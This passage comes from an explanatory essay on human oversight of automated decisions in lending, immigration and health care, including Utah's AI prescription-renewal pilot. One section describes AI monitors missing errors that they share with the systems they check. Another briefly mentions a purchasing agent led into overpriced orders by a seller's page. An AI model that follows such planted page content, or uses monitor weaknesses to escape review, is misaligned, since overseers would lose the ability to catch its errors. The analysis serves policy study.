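error probability × chance the reviewer catches it × loss > cost of review.

Suppose the software has a 1% chance of being wrong, the reviewer catches half of its errors and a review costs £5. Review then prevents £10 of losses on average if a wrong decision would cost £2,000, but only £1 if it would cost £200. The bank should pay for review only when a wrong decision would cost more than £1,000. Using the same confidence threshold for every case is therefore a mistake, because a small chance of a costly error can justify a review when a larger chance of a cheap one does not.

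The simple rule leaves out the correct decisions that a reviewer reverses. Lonkar's version counts them by using the error rate after review. If the reviewer reverses 0.3% of correct decisions, and each mistake costs the same £2,000, the value of her review falls from £10 to about £4. The bank should then let the software decide.

*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves that sending a group of cases to a reviewer raises accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often on those cases than the software is. A reviewer who is right 80% of the time raises accuracy on cases where the software is right 70% of the time, and lowers it where the software is right 95% of the time. The study also shows that additional review capacity brings diminishing returns, because a well-run system first sends the cases where review helps most.

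The £5 should include the cost of delay as well as wages. In the model of *Queue &amp; AI* (2026), time spent on one file delays every other file in the queue, so the threshold for review rises when reviewers are busy. This is efficient for the bank, but an applicant's chance of a review then depends partly on how many other people applied that day.

*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) examines how much of the allocation of kidneys from deceased donors a cautious system could still automate. Two kinds of model had resolved 20,181 cases. The researchers then audited the models' rules and applied a hypothetical policy that returned cases to people if the rules behind them failed the audit. About 87% of the cases remained eligible for automation. The policy returned about 10% of the cases that both kinds of model had certified, compared with 27% of those certified only by the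 first kind and 39% of those certified only by the second. The figures do not show whether patients would do better.

Escalation depends on an estimate of how likely the software is to be wrong, and that estimate can be wrong too. The EDPS warns against assuming that a system will escalate unusual cases, since it may not be able to detect when a case is beyond its abilities. For the customer with the missing credit limit, the estimated chance of error may be close to zero, in which case nobody reviews her file.

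Errors can also spread from one unreviewed action to the next. Darapaneni and colleagues model an agent whose errors become more harmful as more of its actions go unreviewed. If a review costs £5 and an unreviewed action causes £1.50 of expected harm when everything else is reviewed, no action is worth reviewing under the simple rule. With the spread they assume, the cheapest policy is to review about 22% of actions. By my calculation, this costs £3.64 per action, only slightly less than the £3.75 with no review. Darapaneni and colleagues stress that nobody has measured these quantities in a real deployment.

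### Whose loss counts

A stronger objection to the escalation rule is that the bank counts only its own loss, not the applicant's. A wrong refusal might cost the bank £100 in lost profit and the applicant £2,000, because she has to borrow elsewhere at a higher rate. Reviewing her case is then worth 50p to the bank and £10 to her. A bank that applies the rule correctly will leave her without a review.

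Liability can correct this by making the bank pay for the applicant's loss. If she always recovers her £2,000, the review is worth the full £10 to the bank, which then pays for it. But if only one in ten wrongly refused applicants makes a claim, the bank expects to pay £200 per error and the review is worth £1 to it. To restore the incentive, damages would have to be about ten times the loss, or claiming would have to be much easier.

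The other answer is a fixed right, such as a rule that every refused applicant may have a person review her case, whatever it costs. Darapaneni and colleagues treat such rules as constraints that apply before anyone calculates costs. A fixed right protects people whose losses are small in money or hard to price, and it does not depend on anyone suing. But it may require reviews that do no good, which take reviewers' time away from applicants who need it more.

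### Software that may grant but not refuse

An institution can also let software approve applications but require a person to make any refusal. Canada's immigration department, IRCC, does this with visitor records, which let people extend their stay. According to IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*, a tool approves eligibility in the most routine cases, and officers assess the rest. An officer still carries out the security checks and makes the final decision. For some other types of application, the department automates the whole approval. Its tools do not refuse applications or recommend refusal.

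Germany applies a similar principle to insurance. Section 37 of the Federal Data Protection Act lets an insurer's software decide alone when it grants the customer's request, according to DSGVO-Portal's *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*. If the software applies binding rules on payment for medical treatment and does not grant the request in full, the insurer must provide safeguards for the customer.

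Grant-only automation puts the losses from unreviewed errors mostly on the institution that chose the software. A bank loses money when the software wrongly approves a loan, so it has a reason to investigate. When the software wrongly refuses one, most of the harm falls on the applicant, and the bank may never find out. This arrangement therefore narrows the gap between the two sides of the escalation calculation without a lawsuit.

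This safeguard works less well when the software's sorting influences the officer. New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* reports on how the department sorts temporary visa applications before officers decide them. Immigration lawyer Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed says that internal figures suggest officers spend under two minutes on each application, and that officers who see a high-risk flag are more likely to look for reasons to refuse. Another lawyer, Yameena Ansari, says applicants have no formal way to challenge how the software classifies them. The department replies that its tools do not make or alter decisions, that officers are trained to assess everyone fairly, and that refused applicants receive written reasons.

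*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) compared the department's impact assessment with thousands of forum posts by applicants. According to New Canadian Media, it found that applicants guess at the rules from other people's cases. People who post on forums are probably not typical, and their posts cannot show whether the triage changed any result. But the posts show that the right to have a human make any refusal means little to applicants who cannot tell how their files reached that person.

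Delay is another way to disadvantage people without refusing them. If software learns what counts as "routine" from past approvals, it will approve fewer people from groups that officers used to refuse, leaving more of them to wait longer. An institution can also grant a benefit and later demand the money back, as happened in Robodebt, so a grant-only rule needs to cover demands for repayment too.

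The principle does not work at all where approving one person means refusing others, as when software allocates a kidney, a job or the last place in a school.

### Logs and random samples

A log records what the system did so that somebody can reconstruct it later. For each loan decision, the bank should store the applicant's data as it stood that day, the version of the software, the score and the result. Lonkar would also record what the reviewer did, when and why, and would count separately the machine errors that reviewers corrected, the machine errors they accepted, and the correct results they needlessly changed. The bank needs these counts to calculate whether its reviewers help.

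If a log kept the score but not the data behind it, nobody could discover from it that the model had substituted the customer's highest past balance for her missing credit limit. A log can also omit the use of automation. Ansari says that the records Canadian visa applicants can obtain contain no simple note of whether automated triage played a role.

Logs let the bank draw random samples for people to check thoroughly. Checking 3,000 decisions at five minutes each takes 250 hours, or about 31 working days for one person. Reviewing every decision would take 104 people every day. If the bank finds one error in the 3,000, the upper limit on the error rate is about 0.16%, compared with 0.1% with no errors, and the bank can investigate the cause.

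When people review only a sample of automated decisions, the sample must include cases that nobody suspects. German tax offices can assess returns fully automatically, and *Artificial Intelligence and Taxation* explains that officials manually check the returns that a risk management system flags. German tax law also requires checks on a sufficient number of randomly chosen returns, lets officials pick cases themselves, and requires regular reviews of whether the system meets its objectives. Without the random cases, the tax offices would learn only about the kinds of error that the system already detects.

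The EDPS suggests checking high-risk or low-confidence cases more often, which makes sense if the bank corrects its error rate for the uneven sampling. Suppose 1,000 applicants have short credit histories and 9,000 have long ones. The bank checks 100 of the short histories and finds six errors, then checks 180 of the long ones and finds one. The raw error rate is 7 in 280, or 2.5%. But each short history checked represents 10 applicants and each long one represents 50, so the estimate is 6 × 10 + 1 × 50 = 110 errors among the 10,000 applicants, or 1.1%.

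According to the EDPS, sampling is limited because it happens after the decision has taken effect and does not directly help people outside the sample. If the bank checks 300 of its 10,000 daily decisions, an applicant who was wrongly refused has a 3% chance that anyone will review her case. Otherwise, she benefits only if the bank finds the same fault in someone else's file and then searches its log for every other case with that fault.

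### Drift and unequal error rates

A system can gradually lose accuracy without anyone changing it, as incoming cases stop resembling those on which engineers built and tested it. This is called drift, and it can follow a recession or a change in how a credit bureau reports data. Small samples often miss it. If the bank checks 300 decisions a month and its normal error rate is 1%, it expects three errors a month. An alarm set at seven or more errors would go off falsely about once in 30 months, but if the error rate doubled, it would go off in only about 39% of months. With 1,000 checks a month and an alarm set at 17 or more errors, it would go off in about 78%.

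Lenders also learn about loan errors late, because a borrower may take two years to default, and they rarely learn whether someone they refused would have repaid. They can track the inputs sooner. Lonkar recommends monitoring the mix of cases, the system's confidence and how often reviewers correct it, and repeating the tests when the inputs or the software change.

Unequal error rates are even harder to see in an average. Suppose the software is wrong about 1% of all applicants but 5% of a minority that makes up one applicant in 20. A sample of 300 includes about 15 people from the minority, and there is a 46% chance that the software made no mistakes about them. The bank has to sample the minority separately and in larger numbers, so it must know who belongs to it. As in the Dutch case, a ban on holding data about origin would make this check much harder.

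### Software that checks software

A bank may also add a second program, called a monitor, to check the first. The monitor receives the same case and flags the decision if it reaches a different answer or finds something suspicious. Unlike a review of sampled past decisions, a monitor can check every decision before it takes effect.

However, a monitor does little if it makes the same mistakes as the system it checks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, make the same mistakes. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the one-third expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. A monitor that flags only disagreement would therefore miss about 60% of the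 errors that both models make.

Using a monitor from a different company helps only a little. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company share more errors, but so do more accurate models, even when their makers and designs differ. When the researchers used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it would have given the same ones. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

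Models also tend to make similar errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of three models from different companies on 568 questions and found an average correlation between their errors of 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. For human forecasters, the correlation is typically 0.1 to 0.3. All these studies test models on questions with known answers, and the overlap in a bank's files could be larger or smaller.

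A better monitor uses evidence that the first system did not. One of Lonkar's invented bank statements shows a balance of 2,610,250 rupees, a payroll payment of 480,000 and a new balance of 2,130,250. If the software reads the payment as money coming in, the new balance should be 3,090,250, and the mismatch with the stated balance exposes the error. This arithmetic check shares no training data with the software, but it would miss an error that left the balance unchanged, such as a payment attributed to the wrong supplier.

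*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates software that checks cases in SNAP, the American food-benefit programme, and sends suspected errors to people. Even when the simulated software flags every error it can detect, other types of error remain. In the design that combines the software with ordinary review, only unflagged cases remain eligible for that review, so a reviewer who mishandles a flag may be the last person to look at the case. The simulation depends on assumed rates, but this design problem would exist at any rates.

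### Automatic stops

An automatic stop halts a system when a measurement crosses a set limit, without waiting for a person to notice. Trading firms use such kill switches. Ahn describes the parts an automatic stop for AI needs: an independent monitor, a gate that every consequential action must pass, a safe state to fall back on, a protected record of events and a named person who authorises the restart. Ahn does not present this as a new kind of safety switch and has not built or tested it.

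A rule that stopped the manufacturer's purchasing agent after five orders from the same seller at a raised price would have reduced the overcharge from 333,000 rupees to about 42,000. Such a stop limits how far an error spreads, which matters most when one fault affects every case. It cannot undo the five orders, and it will not trigger if the error does not affect anything the monitor measures.

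Choosing the safe state can be difficult. A bank that stops approving loans for an hour causes little harm, but a welfare agency that stops paying benefits may leave people without food, so it should probably fall back to repeating the last correct payment. False alarms can also weaken the safeguard. If staff restart the system every few days after finding nothing wrong, they may begin to restart it without checking, and the named person becomes another token reviewer.

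### Why appeals are not enough

Legislators favour appeals, and 12 of the 19 policies on solely automated decisions that Green examined explicitly give people a right to human intervention afterwards. The person reviewing the decision should have the authority to change it and should form a view before seeing the original decision. The EDPS describes a similar arrangement in which two reviewers assess the same case separately so that neither influences the other.

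Few errors reach the person who decides appeals. If the software wrongly refuses 200 people a day, one in 20 of them appeals, and that person corrects half of the errors appealed, 195 people remain wrongly refused. The one-in-20 rate is an assumption, but most people in the Robodebt pilots never contacted the department, even though they could end up with a debt. People may not know that they can appeal, may assume that the computer is right, or may need the loan before an appeal would be decided. Those with the least time and money are probably the least likely to appeal. Nobody appeals a mistake in their favour, so wrongful approvals can't be found through appeals.

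A bank needs a random sample of its decisions to estimate its error rate. It cannot use appeals, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. If half of all appeals succeed, this does not mean that half of all refusals are wrong. A low number of appeals does not mean that the system is accurate, either.

An appeal also corrects one result and leaves the software unchanged, as happened with Robodebt. Each successful appeal should therefore lead to a search for similar cases. When the customer with the missing credit limit wins, the bank should find every applicant in its log for whom the model made the same substitution, rescore them and write to those it refused. Her appeal then helps people who never appealed, but only if the bank keeps a good log and a rule requires it to search.

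### Outside audit

A bank that runs its own tests and keeps its own logs has an interest in good results, so an outside auditor draws its own sample, repeats the tests and checks whether the other safeguards work. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) wants auditors to examine the human reviewers as well as the software. Auditors would check how often reviewers agree with the software, whether they have enough time and whether their employer discourages them from disagreeing.

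The EDPS also describes a 2023 proposal by Laux, based on the idea that institutions earn trust by planning for failure and self-interest. Auditors would serve limited terms or rotate, so that they do not become attached to the organisation they examine. Several people would share each oversight decision, courts could hear challenges, and organisations would publish their tests of how well human oversight works. A drawback of rotation is that each new auditor must learn the system from the beginning.

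An audit can fail because the auditor has no access or no power. When England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, the Royal Statistical Society offered to help review it. According to the EDPS, Ofqual responded with non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement. An external advisory group could not change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

Secrecy sometimes has a legitimate purpose. IRCC keeps its tools' rules internal to prevent fraud, and German tax law forbids publishing details of the risk system if this could endanger uniform taxation. An auditor bound by confidentiality could still examine the rules and the risk system. The public would have to trust the auditor's conclusion, so it matters more that the audited organisation does not choose the auditor.

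### Liability and compulsory insurance

Liability makes someone pay for harm that the other safeguards did not prevent. If a claimant must prove that a bank was careless, she needs to know how the software worked, what the bank tested and what a careful bank would have done. Under strict liability, she need only prove that the system caused her loss. Strict liability suits automated decisions better in this respect, though it may discourage useful systems that make unavoidable errors.

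Proving the cause can be difficult. Darapaneni and colleagues trace the purchasing agent's bad orders to the seller's page, the process that retrieved it, the model that followed it, the permission to order and the monthly review that came too late. Each party can blame another, as the scoring company and the bank could after a wrongful loan refusal. Logs help divide the blame, and the law can also make one company liable in advance, as some legislators do for driverless vehicles. That company can then recover money from its suppliers by contract, and the victim does not have to wait for those claims to be settled.

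Liability also influences how much a company spends on prevention. Darapaneni and colleagues borrow a result from the economics of information security that, under broad assumptions, a firm should spend at most about 37% of its expected loss. Suppose a bank's software is expected to cause £10 million of harm a year, of which the bank bears £1 million. By this rule, the bank would spend at most £370,000 on all its controls. If it bore the whole loss, it could justify up to £3.7 million. Nobody has tested whether the result holds for automated decisions, but it shows how strongly the budget for sampling and review depends on the share of the loss the company bears.

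A company can also go bankrupt before it pays damages. Compulsory insurance, which many countries already require of drivers, ensures that the money is available. It also gives the insurer a reason to ask for test results and to charge more for badly controlled systems. The insurer can set premiums this way only if it can tell good systems from bad ones, and for a new system it has no claims history. A flat premium would remove much of the incentive that liability created to control systems well.

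Insurers also rely on claims being more or less independent, so that premiums from many customers cover the losses of a few. If 100 banks use the same scoring software, one faulty update can produce claims against all of them in the same week. Kim and colleagues found errors in common across models, which suggests that buying from different suppliers would not fully remove the problem. An insurer could respond by capping what it pays, but then the people harmed by the largest failures would be the least likely to be fully compensated.

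## Health care: AI that diagnoses, prescribes and refuses cover

In the United States, the main safeguard on health care AI depends on what the software does. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal regulator of drugs and medical devices, must authorise software that diagnoses disease before a company can sell it. Utah is testing software that renews prescriptions, with doctors checking every case at first and fewer cases later. Several states let an insurer's software approve treatment but allow only a clinician to refuse it.

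### A diagnosis without a doctor

Diabetes can damage the retina, often before the patient notices anything wrong, and eventually cause blindness. Doctors recommend regular eye examinations, but many people with diabetes miss them. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, the first device to screen for this damage without a clinician interpreting the result. Staff at an ordinary doctor's practice photograph the patient's eyes. If the software reports more than mild disease, the practice refers the patient to an eye specialist. If not, the software recommends another test in 12 months.

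Before the trial, the company set targets for the software to detect more than 85% of patients with the disease (sensitivity) and clear more than 82.5% of those without it (specificity). Michael Abràmoff and colleagues reported the results in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2018. They recruited 900 people at ten practices and compared the software's answers with those of a specialist reading centre that used more detailed images. Among the 819 people with usable results, the software detected 173 of the 198 with more than mild disease (87%) and correctly cleared 556 of the other 621 (90%).

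The software therefore missed 25 people who had the disease and referred 65 who did not need a referral. In a practice where 10% of patients have the disease, 1,000 tests would find about 87 of the 100 cases and send about 94 healthy people to a specialist, so slightly more than half of the referrals would be unnecessary. An unnecessary referral takes up an appointment, while a patient whose disease is missed may wait a year for the next test. Because the trial included only 198 cases, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 82% to 91%, and the lower end is below the company's target.

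The FDA limited the 2018 authorisation to adults with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinal disease, and to one model of camera. Staff can check both limits before the test.

IDx-DR went through the De Novo route, which is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. Later eye-screening products could use the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Most AI devices take this route. It is quicker, but the evidence for a new product may rest partly on its similarity to an older one.

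### Approving updates in advance

A company normally needs a new FDA submission before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. AI developers often want to retrain a model on new data, which can trigger this requirement. In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device, and the agency finalised its guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024.

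In the plan, the company describes each change it intends to make, sets out how it will develop and test the change, and assesses the risks. For example, a maker of eye-screening software might plan to support a second camera. Its protocol would specify how many patients it will photograph with the new camera and what sensitivity and specificity the software must reach. The company can use the plan to release the update without returning to the FDA only if the software passes. The plan would not cover a version that also detected glaucoma, because that would change what the device is for.

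The FDA reviews the test in advance, but the company runs it and judges the result, so the size of the test and the number of attempts matter. Suppose retraining has reduced the software's sensitivity to 83%, and the company tests it on 198 people with the disease against a pass mark of 85%. The software would still pass about one time in five by chance. If the company tried three such versions, each on a new group of patients, at least one would pass about half the time. A plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or require a larger test after each failure.

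### Software that a clinician can check

Some medical software needs no FDA authorisation because the law treats the health professional using it as the safeguard. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software is not a medical device if it does not analyse medical images or signals, works with medical information such as patient records or guidelines, supports a health professional's decision, and lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendation.

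The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. It had previously expected exempt software to offer a list of options. It now does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, as long as only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

A single recommendation is easier to use but also easier to accept without thinking. The exemption depends on whether a doctor can check the reasoning, not on whether doctors do check or how many errors they catch. A company can satisfy it by displaying the relevant guideline and the patient's data. The experiments on automation bias suggest that being able to check a recommendation can be very different from checking it and catching errors.

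Eye-screening software cannot use the exemption because it analyses images. Software that deals directly with patients cannot use it either, which matters for Utah's pilot.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Doctronic is an American company whose chatbot gives people health information. In Utah, its software can also renew prescriptions, which normally only licensed professionals may do. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive certain rules to let companies test AI under supervision, and the Doctronic pilot began in January 2026.

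The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025. A patient first proves her identity and photographs her prescription label or pill bottle. The software looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a national prescription database. It then asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and whether she has had side effects, new illnesses or allergies, and checks for interactions with her other medicines. If everything fits the guidelines, the software renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it sends the case to a doctor. The patient or pharmacist can also ask for one.

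The software may not start a new treatment or change an existing one. The original list had 192 drugs, including common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list excludes controlled substances, injectable drugs, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

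Doctors' checks decrease in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Review by a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, afterwards |

The agreement sets the first threshold at 250 patients in total, though some press reports describe it as 250 cases for each class of drug. The drug list has nine classes, so 250 per class would mean 2,250 patients. If each of the 250 patients renewed one drug, doctors would see an average of 1.3 renewals for each of the 192 drugs before the phase ended. Even if none of those patients came to harm, the rule of three would show only that the rate of harm is probably below 1.2%. It would show almost nothing about blood thinners, which make up 5 of the 192 drugs and can cause dangerous bleeding.

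The agreement also lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often its software approves renewals and how often doctors agree, but it sets no pass marks, so Utah officials will decide whether the results are good enough after seeing them. The makers of the eye-screening software, by contrast, had to reach figures they had fixed in advance.

### The first five months

In May, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the software proposed renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the proposed renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the remaining 9%. They judged 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

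Of 1,000 requests, the software would propose renewing 720. Doctors would approve about 655 of these and want more information about 65. Without a doctor's check, those 65 would go to the pharmacy. The software would escalate the other 280, and doctors would consider about 193 of them rightly escalated and about 87 suitable for renewal.

The 65 prescriptions were not necessarily dangerous. A second doctor reviewed the cases in which the first wanted more information. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that at least one of the two doctors found renewal appropriate in 97% of cases, which leaves about 22 of the 720 in which neither did. Doctronic itself rated none of the early disagreements above "minor-to-moderate risk", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.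 After about three months, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident.

The 97% figure favors the software because the second doctor looked only at cases where the first had doubts, so a second opinion could remove an objection but never add one. If second doctors had also read the 655 approved cases and wanted more information in 9% of them, they would have raised about 59 new objections. *Healthcare AI*, a State of Utah slide presentation to the medical board, says doctors agree with the software as often as they agree with each other. That comparison is fairer, but two doctors can agree and both miss a problem that is not in the information the software collected.

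Doctronic's own doctors did the review, and the state has since started an independent evaluation. The American College of Physicians, a professional body for internal medicine specialists, objects that agreement rates alone do not show that the tool is safe for independent use. A better test would have doctors decide before seeing the software's proposal, then follow the patients to check for harm.

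Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals in response to the overly cautious escalations. Patients would benefit from those 87 renewals. But if the company relaxed the threshold so that half of the 280 escalated requests went through, and these had the same mix as the rest, about 97 of the 140 new renewals would be ones that doctors had wanted to see. A retuned system would also differ from the one doctors reviewed in phase 1. A change control plan like the FDA's would require the company to say in advance how it would test the new version.

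Phase 3 would leave most such cases unexamined. Suppose the software issues 1,000 renewals a month and a doctor would question 90 of them. Reviewing a 10% sample would find about 9 of those and miss about 81. If one renewal in 1,000 were seriously dangerous, the sample would have about a one in ten chance of including it. A patient whose wrong renewal is not reviewed has to rely on her pharmacist or notice the problem herself.

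### The medical board's objections and the state's reply

In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on doctors' licences, asked officials to suspend the pilot immediately. It had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. The board argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, in which a doctor may adjust the dose, look for side effects and interactions, and check that the drug still works. Patients who keep renewing without this review may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

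The next day, the state refused to suspend the pilot. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that practising doctors had reviewed the plan before launch, that a doctor was still approving every renewal, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it did not meet safety benchmarks. They invited the board to examine the data and future proposals. This answered the demand for immediate suspension well, but the board's argument applies mainly to the later phases, when renewals would go out before a doctor saw them.

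Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, raised different objections in *JAMA Health Forum* in March. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) summarises them: there was little evidence before launch of how well the software performed, nobody planned an independent evaluation or publication of Doctronic's findings, and the company's terms disclaimed liability. Doctors also use expiring prescriptions to get patients in for a check-up, and automatic renewal removes that opportunity. Mello warned of "scope creep", in which a company significantly changes an accepted tool without the scrutiny the original received.

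The state has acted on several of these points. It published the five-month results, arranged an outside evaluation and later listed Mello as a member of its health care AI advisory group. In a memorandum of 6 May, it recommended removing the clause under which Doctronic "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", and lifting a cap that limited damages for claims about renewals to the greater of $200 or six months' fees.

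The doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible for it. Under the agreement, the state will not discipline a clinician merely for being the named prescriber on the software's renewals. That is fair if she never saw the patient, but it makes the company's responsibility more important. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Mello says the courts have not yet worked out whether such a company bears the same responsibility as a doctor.

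The most difficult issue is that the software lacks some of the patient's medical information. The pharmacy database shows which drugs a patient has received, but not her kidney function, her blood pressure or a hospital doctor's decision to stop a drug. In its memorandum, the state acknowledged that this history matters most in managing chronic disease, which is what the pilot is for. It nevertheless recommended encouraging patients to share their medical records or speak to a doctor by video, without requiring either.

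The state's reason was that ordinary renewals are often no better informed. Covering doctors approve requests from a queue with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill without a prescriber's approval. About 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, so a strict requirement would exclude many of the people the pilot could help most. As with Huq's argument about officials, the fair comparison is with the care patients actually get, which for some is no medicine. Researchers have linked failure to take prescribed medicines to about 125,000 American deaths a year, though trouble renewing a prescription accounts for only part of that. After the pilot's first three months, the state had no robust evidence of its benefits.

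The memorandum is less convincing on the drugs themselves. It argues that full medical records matter less because the list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But it also proposes that patients taking any of three blood thinners have current laboratory values on file, and that patients taking chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, have a blood test within 30 days of the first refill. It recommends removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the state has dropped two drugs.

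The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The FDA's exemption for software that a professional can check does not seem to fit Doctronic's chatbot, which patients use directly and which will eventually act before a doctor reviews its decisions. Doctronic regards its software as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and its executives would not say whether they had asked the FDA for permission, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

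### Where the pilot stands

In July the company expected to move soon to fully automated renewals. It was still in phase 1 in October, nine months after launch, when Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report, described doctors as approving every renewal before it reached the pharmacy. The agreement's original 12 months ended in late October, and it allows one extension of up to a year.

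It is also unclear how much review phase 2 will involve. The agreement requires doctors to review every decision for the next 1,000 patients, but Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will sample 10% of cases. Doctors would then review decisions for about 100 patients instead of 1,000. If they found no errors, the upper limit on the error rate would be about 3% instead of 0.3%.

Utah has approved other pilots with stricter terms. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) describes a second renewal service, August AI, which will have outside evaluators, better access to health records and a formula for rating each drug's risk. HealthDay reports that August AI needs regulators' written approval before it reduces human oversight.

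Nolla Health's software goes further than Doctronic's because it writes new prescriptions, though only for eight acne treatments applied to the skin. A doctor checks the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they go out, reviews the next 400 patients' weekly after they go out, and then reviews at least 10% each month. Nolla met the medical board before the state approved its pilot, and a doctor chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. The 100-patient threshold is lower than Doctronic's and averages about 12 patients per drug, but the likely side effects are redness and dryness.

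### Insurers that may approve but not refuse

American health insurers often pay for treatment only if they consider it medically necessary, and software helps them decide. Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, an insurer may use AI, an algorithm or other software in its reviews, and the software may approve care. But only a licensed physician or another health professional competent in the clinical issues may deny, delay or modify care for lack of medical necessity. The software must take account of the patient's own medical history and may not rely only on group data.

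Other states have followed with different wording. Since September 2025, Texas has forbidden automated systems to make such refusals "wholly or partly". Nebraska's law, in force since January 2026, bars insurers from using AI as the sole basis for a refusal. Arizona's, in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to review each refusal individually and exercise independent medical judgement.

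These differences matter because a refusal that a doctor confirms with one click arguably no longer falls under a "sole basis" rule. Arizona's wording is harder to satisfy that way, but to enforce it a regulator would need to know how the doctor reached her decision. None of these laws sets a minimum time for reading a file.

Cigna, one of the largest American insurers, shows why the time doctors spend on each claim matters. In March 2023 ProPublica reported, citing internal company documents, that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software called PXDX compared the test or procedure with the patient's diagnosis and flagged claims that did not match Cigna's list. Doctors could then sign the refusals in batches. At that rate, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes each.

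Cigna disputes ProPublica's account. It says that PXDX is simple sorting technology, not AI, and that it speeds up payment for common, inexpensive procedures. It also says that patients have already received the care before the software checks the claim. If so, a refusal would not stop someone from having an operation, but the patient may still have to pay the bill. Arguing that PXDX is not AI would not help Cigna under California's law, which covers any software tool.

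No court has found that Cigna's doctors ignored their duties. Patients sued in California, and in March 2025 a federal judge allowed part of the case to continue. At that stage a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true, so the ruling is not evidence that they are.

A doctor formally made each of Cigna's refusals, so the process might have complied with a rule that required only a human signature. California's rule is stronger because it requires a clinician to decide medical necessity, and a regulator with Cigna's time records could argue that 1.2 seconds is too short to make that decision. A patient without those records would see only a doctor's name on the refusal letter.

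### The UnitedHealth case

UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, uses software called nH Predict to estimate how long an older patient will need in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. The software compares the patient with similar past patients. The families of two patients who died sued the company in Minnesota in November 2023. They allege that it used the estimates to cut off payment against the advice of the patients' own doctors, and that it pressed its staff to keep close to the predictions. UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. It says the tool helps staff plan care, and that medical directors make those decisions under the rules of Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over.

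In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims but let two proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. Both depend on whether clinical staff and physicians made the coverage decisions, as UnitedHealth's policies promised. As in the Cigna case, the ruling did not decide whether the allegations were true.

The complaint's best-known figure is a 90% error rate for nH Predict, which the plaintiffs base on how often patients won their appeals. They also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. On those figures, 100,000 refusals would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals, leaving 99,800 refusals untested. As with appeals against a bank's decisions, the appealed cases are not a random sample, so the software's overall error rate is unknown, though probably below 90%.

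Investigators for a US Senate subcommittee reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm, had increased its refusals of requests for this kind of care from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while it was automating more of its process. The increase is consistent with the families' account, but the figures do not show that nH Predict caused it or that the additional refusals were wrong.

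### Plans that state law cannot reach

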